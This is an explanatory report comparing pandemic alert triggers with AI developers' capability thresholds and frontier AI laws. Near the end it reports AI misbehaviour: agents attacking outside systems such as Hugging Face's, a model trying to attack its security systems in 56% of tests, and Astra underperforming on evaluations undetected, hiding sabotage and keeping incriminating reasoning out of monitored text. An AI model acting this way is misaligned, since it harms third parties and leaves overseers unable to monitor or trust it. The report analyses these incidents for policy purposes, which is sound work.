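$$p > \frac{C+K}{L+K}.$$

If a needless lockdown would do £20 billion of damage to future compliance, the threshold in the table rises from 25% to 40%. The threshold for ordering tests rises less, because few people would notice or resent a needless order. Missing a disaster also damages trust, which lowers the threshold again.

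### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire American population. Vaccination began in October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. No pandemic followed, and the government stopped the campaign on 16 December after some of the people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disorder.

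David Sencer, the CDC director who had proposed the plan, lost his job. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) put the budget at $137 million and still defended the decision. Sencer had argued in his original memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This is the cost-over-loss argument without a probability, which Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant health secretary, took pride in refusing to give.

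One expert summed up the advisory committee's logic in a table with four boxes, according to *Reflections*, part of the study of the affair that Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) wrote for the next health secretary. The only bad outcome in the table was a pandemic without a vaccination programme, so vaccinating people against a pandemic that never came counted as harmless. That amounts to setting $C$ at zero, which would justify acting on any risk at all. But Neustadt and Fineberg estimated that the side effect killed about one in two million people vaccinated, or roughly 20 people. They also thought the affair had damaged the CDC's reputation, a risk that nobody senior seemed to have considered beforehand.

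Their main criticism was that Sencer had combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to start injecting people. Only manufacturing was urgent, because vaccine makers grew the virus in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed. The government could have made the vaccine and begun vaccinating only after an "automatic trigger", such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer and Millar replied that the virus might then have spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. The critics' answer relied on sceptical state officials, who said afterwards that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Nobody tested this, and two months would be slow against a fast-moving influenza. Still, making the vaccine first and waiting for a trigger would have kept most of the protection and avoided nearly all the harm.

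### The 2009 pandemic and the WHO's phases

Another swine flu virus, of the H1N1 type, emerged in North America in spring 2009. On 11 June the WHO declared a pandemic, Phase 6 on the six-phase scale it then used. The scale measured how widely a virus had spread, not how ill it made people, but the move to Phase 6 activated some governments' advance contracts for vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about six million people. Canada paid $400 million for 50 million doses, according to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*, and vaccinated a third to a half of its population.

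By spring 2010 critics were accusing the WHO of raising a false alarm over swine flu. The Independent's *Governments accused of panicking over swine flu* reported 474 British deaths by mid-April, compared with 2,000 to 4,000 from seasonal influenza in an average year. Some critics alleged that the WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic to enrich vaccine makers. In May 2009, about a month before it declared swine flu a pandemic, the WHO had removed the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website's description of pandemics.

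In *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, Doshi concludes that both sides were partly right. The WHO had never had a formal definition of pandemic influenza, so it could not have changed one. It declared the pandemic under its phase definitions, which did not mention severity. But those definitions had changed, and the virus would not have qualified under the 2005 version because it was not a new subtype.

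The WHO asked outside experts to review its response. Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of 1976, chaired the group. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) reports that the experts found no evidence of commercial influence, and that the WHO had delayed declaring Phase 6 until the spread was undeniable. They criticized the scale, which had more stages than distinct responses, and the lack of a consistent measure of severity. They suggested using as few as three phases and assessing severity separately. National plans had a similar weakness. *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* reports that officials found their plans useful for coordination but eventually set them aside, because the plans compelled a response designed for a much more severe crisis.

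The 2009 alarm was less clearly false than the one in 1976. Confirmed deaths came to about 16,000 by February 2010, but tests miss most influenza deaths, and the CDC later estimated between 151,700 and 575,400 worldwide. BloombergQuint's *How coronavirus compares with 2009's H1N1 in spread and reaction* notes that this is still below the range for an ordinary flu season. But the victims were much younger, and in the United States 87% were under 65. Officials also had alarming data when they placed their orders. In a study of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. The cost-over-loss rule uses the probability estimated at the time of the decision, and a mild outcome does not show that the estimate was unreasonable.

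### Did 2009 make officials slower in 2020?

The best evidence that the mild 2009 pandemic led to complacency comes from Britain. The BBC reported Hallett's finding that it had "lulled" the country into a false sense of security, and the flawed influenza strategy followed in 2011. Her view that earlier scares also contributed to Johnson's lack of urgency is weaker evidence, because it is a judgement about his motives.

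France let its mask stockpile run down. *Santé publique : pour un nouveau départ* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), the report of a French Senate inquiry, found that the state's stock of high-filtration masks fell from 700 million in 2011 to 700,000 in 2016. Most of its surgical masks then failed a quality standard, and officials replaced only a fraction of them. Rebuilding that stock to a billion in 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis. On price alone, restocking made sense if there was more than a 6% chance of needing the masks before they expired. French commentators often blame the mockery that the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, received for overbuying in 2009. That explanation is compatible with the senators', but only theirs is documented. They trace the loss to officials who read expert advice too narrowly, and to the 2018 decision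 not to replace the failed masks.

Some American experts feared raising false alarms in early 2020. Mark Wilson, an epidemiologist, told KFF Health News in *Many US health experts underestimated the coronavirus until it was too late* that people stop paying attention if warnings come too often. That worry is much older than the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and most foreign outbreaks do fade away. Criticism of the WHO's response in 2009 may even have helped the organisation. In *Regulating COVID-19*, Versluis (2020) thought it had played down uncertainty that year and had since learned from the mistake.

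Hong Kong and Singapore are evidence against a general "cry wolf" effect. In May 2009, Hong Kong sealed a hotel with about 300 people inside for a week because one guest had swine flu. Singapore raised its alert level to Orange and lowered it within two weeks. Both responses looked excessive by the end of that year, yet both governments were among the first to act in 2020. They also remembered SARS, which probably mattered more to them than a mild influenza. The 2009 experience seems to have weakened planning and stockpiles in countries with no worse epidemic to remember, but there is little evidence that it delayed particular decisions in January or February 2020.

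### Early once, late the next time

The Czech Republic closed its borders and locked down in mid-March 2020, and within days it became one of the first European countries to require masks in public. By the end of June it had recorded about 350 deaths, and Prague celebrated with a dinner for some 2,000 guests on the Charles Bridge. In August the health minister, Adam Vojtěch, announced that masks would return in many indoor places from September. Prime Minister Andrej Babiš made him scale the rules back within days, with regional elections due in early October. Vojtěch resigned in September, and by late October the country had one of the highest infection rates in the world. It locked down again on 22 October and ended the year with more than 11,000 deaths.

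The Czech government had better tests in August than in March and had seen its own early lockdown work, but it seems to have lost its fear. In March, ministers were looking at Italy, but by August they were looking at their own low numbers, which made the danger seem smaller and the restrictions harder to justify.

Singapore's early response overlooked the dormitories where about 323,000 migrant workers lived, often with a dozen or more to a room. A charity, Transient Workers Count Too, publicly warned in March 2020 that the virus would spread quickly there. The government began sealing dormitories only in April, after clusters had appeared. By December, tests showed that 47% of the residents had been infected. Few died, mainly because most were young. Contact tracing worked well in the rest of the city but could not contain the virus in such crowded housing, even though Singapore had not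 become slower to respond.

Hong Kong's government gained time but failed to use it to get most of the oldest residents vaccinated. By the end of 2021 the city had recorded only 213 COVID-19 deaths, but only about a quarter of people over 80 had received a vaccine dose. Many families saw little reason to risk side effects when there was almost no virus around. Then the Omicron variant got past the border controls, and more than 9,000 people died in the first half of 2022. For a time, the city had the highest COVID-19 death rate in the world. New Zealand had also kept the virus out for long periods, but it had vaccinated nearly all its older people before Omicron spread, and its death rate was far lower.

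None of these governments had dismantled its institutions. But they had acted early in spring 2020 partly because they believed an outbreak would be a disaster, and their success made that belief harder to sustain. Laws and drills can remain in place after that fear fades, but a prime minister can still overrule a minister who wants to act on time, as happened in the Czech Republic.

### When should the measures end?

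The same rule applies to ending measures. If a week of restrictions costs £1 billion and averts £4 billion of harm, they should continue. If vaccines then cut that harm by 90%, a week of restrictions averts only £0.4 billion, so they should end. But a minister who lifts restrictions too soon will be blamed for visible deaths, while the costs of keeping them too long are spread across the population.

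Few governments had exit rules when they first locked down. Some later triggers, such as those in Germany's federal law of 2021, both imposed and lifted restrictions. Britain's plan of February 2021 set four tests for each stage of reopening and at least five weeks between stages, so that officials could see the effect of one before starting the next. When the Delta variant spread, the government applied the tests and postponed the last stage by four weeks.

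Australia's leaders agreed in mid-2021 to ease restrictions when 70% and then 80% of people aged 16 and over had received two vaccine doses. Vaccine coverage was a good exit signal because it was easy to count, could not rise and fall with the epidemic, and let people help end the restrictions by getting vaccinated. New South Wales and Victoria reopened largely as planned. Western Australia promised to open its border on 5 February 2022, then postponed this to March because of Omicron. It had evidence that two doses protected less well against the new variant, but the delay disrupted the plans of people who had relied on the date.

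New Zealand had four alert levels from March 2020, but ministers moved between them by weighing a list of considerations that had no numerical thresholds. In its first report, in November 2024, the country's Royal Commission of Inquiry judged that eliminating the virus had served New Zealand well. It was more critical of the later stages, and thought the government should have prepared sooner for the end of elimination. It accepted that some vaccine mandates had been reasonable, but found that others had covered too many people and lasted too long, which harmed families and social cohesion.

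Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry, which reported a month earlier, estimated that the slow vaccine rollout had delayed reopening at a direct cost of 31 billion Australian dollars. It also found that trust had fallen, partly because governments had not published the evidence behind their decisions, and that Australians would probably not accept many of the same measures again. In both countries the threat was real and the early measures saved many lives, yet the governments still lost some of the public's willingness to comply. The credibility cost $K$ can therefore arise without a false alarm, when restrictions outlast the reasons people were given for them.

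## What tripwires do AI developers and laws set today?

Frontier AI developers have tried to write their tripwires before the danger appears, whereas most governments wrote their numerical pandemic triggers after the virus had arrived. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy copied the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs, so a model with more dangerous abilities would need stricter handling. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

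Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea since 2023, set out the general form in two papers in 2024. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he calls these promises if-then commitments. He argues that people can support them without agreeing on how soon dangerous AI will arrive, because those who expect it soon can expect safeguards soon, while sceptics can expect the commitments to require little more than testing.

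### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 2025, has two thresholds in each of three areas. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the 2025 version in September.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
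| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

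A model at the High level needs strong security during development, and it needs safeguards against severe harm before OpenAI releases it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

For example, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021, so a new model does not look safer just because other recent models already offer the same help.

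OpenAI tests for this ability with automated questions and tasks about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker might get round refusals. It treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI fixes the pass marks in advance, but the figures are not in its framework. If a model scores above the mark, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outsiders. A high score therefore leads to a meeting, much as a first MERS case did in South Korea in 2018.

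If the group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring will catch misusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The framework lists possible safeguards for each argument, but only as examples. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework says so little about the required level of assurance that it is not much of a commitment.

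OpenAI's chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the final decision. He can act without the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The board can reverse him. Outside experts test the model only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival.

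At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified any when it published the framework. This is a stronger promise than most pandemic triggers contained, but OpenAI itself sets the standard for resuming development. OpenAI first placed a model at this level in September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

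### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) sets four thresholds. The first covers AI systems that can help novices make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers systems that can replace the rare experts needed to design new types. The third covers systems with enough access and capacity for subterfuge to sabotage their developer's work. The fourth covers automated research, mainly on AI itself.

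Since version 3 took effect in February 2026, the policy has listed, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendation is usually to make a "strong argument" that the model will not contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Version 3 replaced Anthropic's commitment, still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

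In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that has crossed the research threshold. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, where a binding promise would matter most. Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone might leave the least careful companies in front.

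The research threshold is the most numerical of the four. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The company as a whole can also meet it if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubled speed means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) normally grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it would grow by $g^2$. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so $g = 9$ and doubled progress means an 81-fold increase.

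The threshold is less precise than it looks, because its baseline is how fast AI would improve without much help from AI, and nobody can observe that once researchers use AI every day. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it changed the wording in April 2026 and again in July. The threshold covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed. This is useful because the company can act before lagging data confirm the change. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic used this provision in November to declare the threshold met.

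Anthropic's first policy also included a numerical safety margin. Anthropic tested models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer between a model that passed and the danger threshold. A model that passed could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still fall short of the threshold. Setting a lockdown trigger at an eighth of hospital capacity follows the same reasoning. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Epidemiologists could calculate a margin because they knew roughly how fast cases doubled and how many beds hospitals had. AI developers can measure how fast test scores rise, but not how far a given score is from a usable weapon.

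Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of a risk is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. An outside review is required only when the report covers a model past the research threshold and omits so much that readers could not judge it. The Trust can also request an outside review at any time.

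The nonprofit evaluator METR has carried out one such check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by July. METR saw a private version of the report and other unpublished data, far more than most outsiders get. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the removals affected the findings.

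### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It runs "early-warning evaluations" with alert thresholds below those levels, so an alert should come before the model is dangerous. Of the three companies' approaches, this is the closest to a pandemic trigger set below the point of harm, though here too it is hard to measure how far away that point is. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, called a tracked capability level, in some areas.

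Google DeepMind's original framework only loosely specified how the company would respond to an alert. According to Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, the company would either pause development or deployment or add protocols, such as more precise tests. It also chose safeguards case by case, without saying which ones each level required. Later versions recommend a security level for each threshold and call for a review of the safety case before release, but the company still judges whether that case is good enough.

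### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act has regulated the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Signatories write a safety framework, define risk tiers based largely on capabilities, and go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

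Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act sets no capability level at which the Commission must do this. The Commission therefore has standing authority, like Taiwan's command centre, but no tripwire. Its powers also concern the European market, so it has no clear way to stop a company in California from training a model or using it internally.

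California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but the developers choose the thresholds themselves. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is very little for a company of this size.

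New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. As a result, neither state can use these laws to stop a dangerous model if its developer has published a framework and followed it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for governments to block models that cross set thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

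A law that makes companies keep their own promises could still turn voluntary tripwires into binding ones. But companies can keep their legal promises in a separate document from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules, and describes some practices in its Preparedness Framework as going beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents. A company that breaks a promise made only in a voluntary policy may therefore not be breaking the law.

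### Counting computing power

These laws decide which models to cover partly by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, while California and New York set the line for a frontier model at $10^{26}$. A common approximation for the main stage of training is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which puts it above the European threshold and below the American one.

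Computing power is an attractive signal because developers can estimate it before training starts, but can test for a dangerous ability only once a model exists. The EU uses this by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will.

Training compute is also a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today will take about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years and fewer than even the European threshold in three.

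The EU has a partial remedy for models that its threshold misclassifies. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as models above it, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but legislators would have to adopt them.

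Another possible signal is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

### Which part is weakest?

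The table rates each tripwire on the four parts of a complete one.

| Tripwire | Signal | Level | Response | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Partial: tests of related tasks | Poor: no published pass mark | Partial: no release without safeguards OpenAI finds sufficient | Poor: its leaders decide |
| OpenAI, Critical | Partial: tests and expert trials | Partial: a detailed description that needs judgement | Good: halt until safeguards are specified | Poor: its leaders decide |
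| Anthropic, automated research | Partial: observed and expected progress | Partial: a doubling from an estimated baseline | Poor: security work, monitoring and reports, with delay only in some situations | Poor: its leaders decide, with some outside review |
| Google DeepMind, critical levels | Partial: early-warning tests | Poor: a description in words | Partial: safeguards and a review before release | Poor: the company decides |
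| EU AI Act | Good: training compute | Good: $10^{25}$ operations | Partial: notify, test and reduce risks | Good: developers, by law |
| California and New York | Good: training compute | Good: $10^{26}$ operations | Poor: publish a framework and follow it | Partial: large developers, with small fines |

The weakest part of the companies' frameworks is that the people who would lose money by stopping decide whether a level has been reached, and they can rewrite it. A vague level would matter less if someone independent interpreted it. South Korea's government and the German states had clear numbers and still avoided acting on them when they had the same freedom to interpret or rewrite them.

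The response is usually the weakest part of the tripwires in these laws. Crossing a precise numerical threshold leads to notices, tests and published documents, but any decision to halt a model depends on somebody's judgement, as closures did under the Asian alert scales.

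## What happened when AI models neared or reached a threshold?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each tightened safeguards for a model before they were sure it had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic did so in May 2025 over chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI in August 2026 over cyberattacks. Between those dates, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind. Keeping that promise could have been much more expensive than tightening safeguards.

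### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model could help people with modest skills make a chemical or biological weapon. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model past that threshold. Anthropic activated them without determining whether Opus 4 had crossed it.

ASL-3 covers misuse and theft. Anthropic built classifiers to prevent misuse. These are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The company also tightened security to prevent theft of the model's weights, which are the numbers, produced by training, that anyone would need to run a copy.

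Anthropic explained the difficulty more fully in February 2026, calling it a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended.

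Because the evidence was ambiguous, Anthropic treated the model as dangerous until the company could show otherwise. The WHO's emergency committee had no such rule in January 2020, when its members split over whether to declare an emergency.

The threshold seems to have changed what Anthropic did. The company says it developed its classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard. This is its own account, but it had published the threshold and the required safeguards well before it had a model that might need them. The change has lasted, since the current policy still commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections for such models, whatever its rivals do.

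However, about a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing the weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

Outsiders could test the classifiers by trying to get past them, and hundreds of people have done so through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The public had no similar way to check the security around the weights or whether the model had crossed the threshold.

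### The dropped promise to pause

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptably low. The company's main argument was that if it paused, careless rivals could take the lead, which would also leave Anthropic unable to do safety research on the most capable models.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its future standards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Under the old policy, a model that required such security could have forced Anthropic to stop until that security became possible.

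The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act. But it could not make a strong case while it was unsure whether its models had crossed one, and American policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, describes another of Anthropic's reasons. If declaring a threshold crossed would trigger a pause or very costly safeguards, a company has an incentive not to declare it. A strict promise could therefore make the company's public statements about danger less reliable.

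Williams and Freund, who were giving their own views and not GovAI's, at first disliked the change but became more positive. They had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards whenever a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used this clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its own model added little risk even if that was false. Williams and Freund thought it was better to drop the promise openly, and they valued version 3's new regular risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

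They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn heavy criticism and perhaps regulation, but admitting to a high risk in a report probably won't. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

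Other critics focused on trust. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had announced the change before it had to break its promise, but thought the company had benefited from people believing that promise. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Yet Habryka also called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, and that the new commitments allowed more outside checking.

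Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause before it had to act on it, so we can't tell whether the company would have kept it. The policy had led Anthropic to adopt safeguards it could manage, but the company dropped the part that might have stopped its work. The German states had likewise avoided using their emergency brake once it meant closing shops. Anthropic can still choose to slow down without such a promise. Ortutay reported that later in 2026 the company delayed training its latest model over safety concerns.

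This was the easiest of the three changes for outsiders to see, because anyone could compare the old policy with the new one. But even careful readers of the old policy had disagreed about how firm its promise was.

Version 3 also removed the policy's references to cyber operations. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations but had never made them a formal risk category, and the new policy did not explain the removal. Six months later, a model reached OpenAI's highest threshold for the first time, because of the risk of cyberattacks.

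### OpenAI slows work on Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter security controls. These included isolated test environments, limits on Astra's access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for its weights. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and reported on 18 August that a significant number of these jobs were still on hold.

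OpenAI had another reason to slow down. During a test in July, its agents had attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. In a statement on 18 August, OpenAI gave both the attack and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing its work, but its accounts show which of the two reasons led to most of the individual measures.

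| Measure | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use online tools | Immediately after the July incident | Incident |
| Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | After the July incident | Incident |
| Paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | From 7 August | Threshold |
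| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and testing | From 7 August | Threshold |
| Held back the largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Probably both |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | From its release on 3 September | Threshold |

The two-week training pause was therefore mainly a response to the incident. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had used the pause to strengthen its training systems after the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the slowdown might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. This is fair if those concerns include the July attack, but it overstates the threshold's own effect.

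The threshold still had an effect. Under it, stricter rules applied to a model that had not been involved in the attack, and OpenAI acted before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold. We can't tell whether the company would have acted as quickly without the attack a few weeks earlier. Its staff were already strengthening their systems and had just seen what a less capable model could do.

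These precautions required substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The monitoring system checks a model's internal activity as the model works and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

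### From a possible threshold to a release

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

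In its framework, OpenAI promises a halt at the Critical level. That halt never formally applied to Astra, because OpenAI declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement that rated it Critical. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after first saying it could not rule out a Critical rating.

This doesn't mean OpenAI evaded its rule. It had restricted work on Astra since 7 August, when the rating was still uncertain, which is how an early warning should work. But OpenAI was judging its own model and had a commercial interest in the result. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue.

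Astra's safeguards were better than those on the previous model, but not complete. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other protections in place for requests that Astra failed to refuse. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

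OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems when given very hard tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

However, Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over this text than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage.

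Astra did these things when instructed to, and OpenAI found that it was generally less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. But if a model can underperform without anyone noticing, a low score is weaker evidence that it is below the threshold, which is a serious problem for a tripwire based on tests.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, three weeks after the first warning, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. The stricter monitoring lasted longer than the pauses, and OpenAI extended a similar monitoring system to outside users when it released Astra.

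In August, the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of Astra's abilities. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published stronger outside evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, but GPT-6 Astra, the model released in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both did so without help in every completed run.

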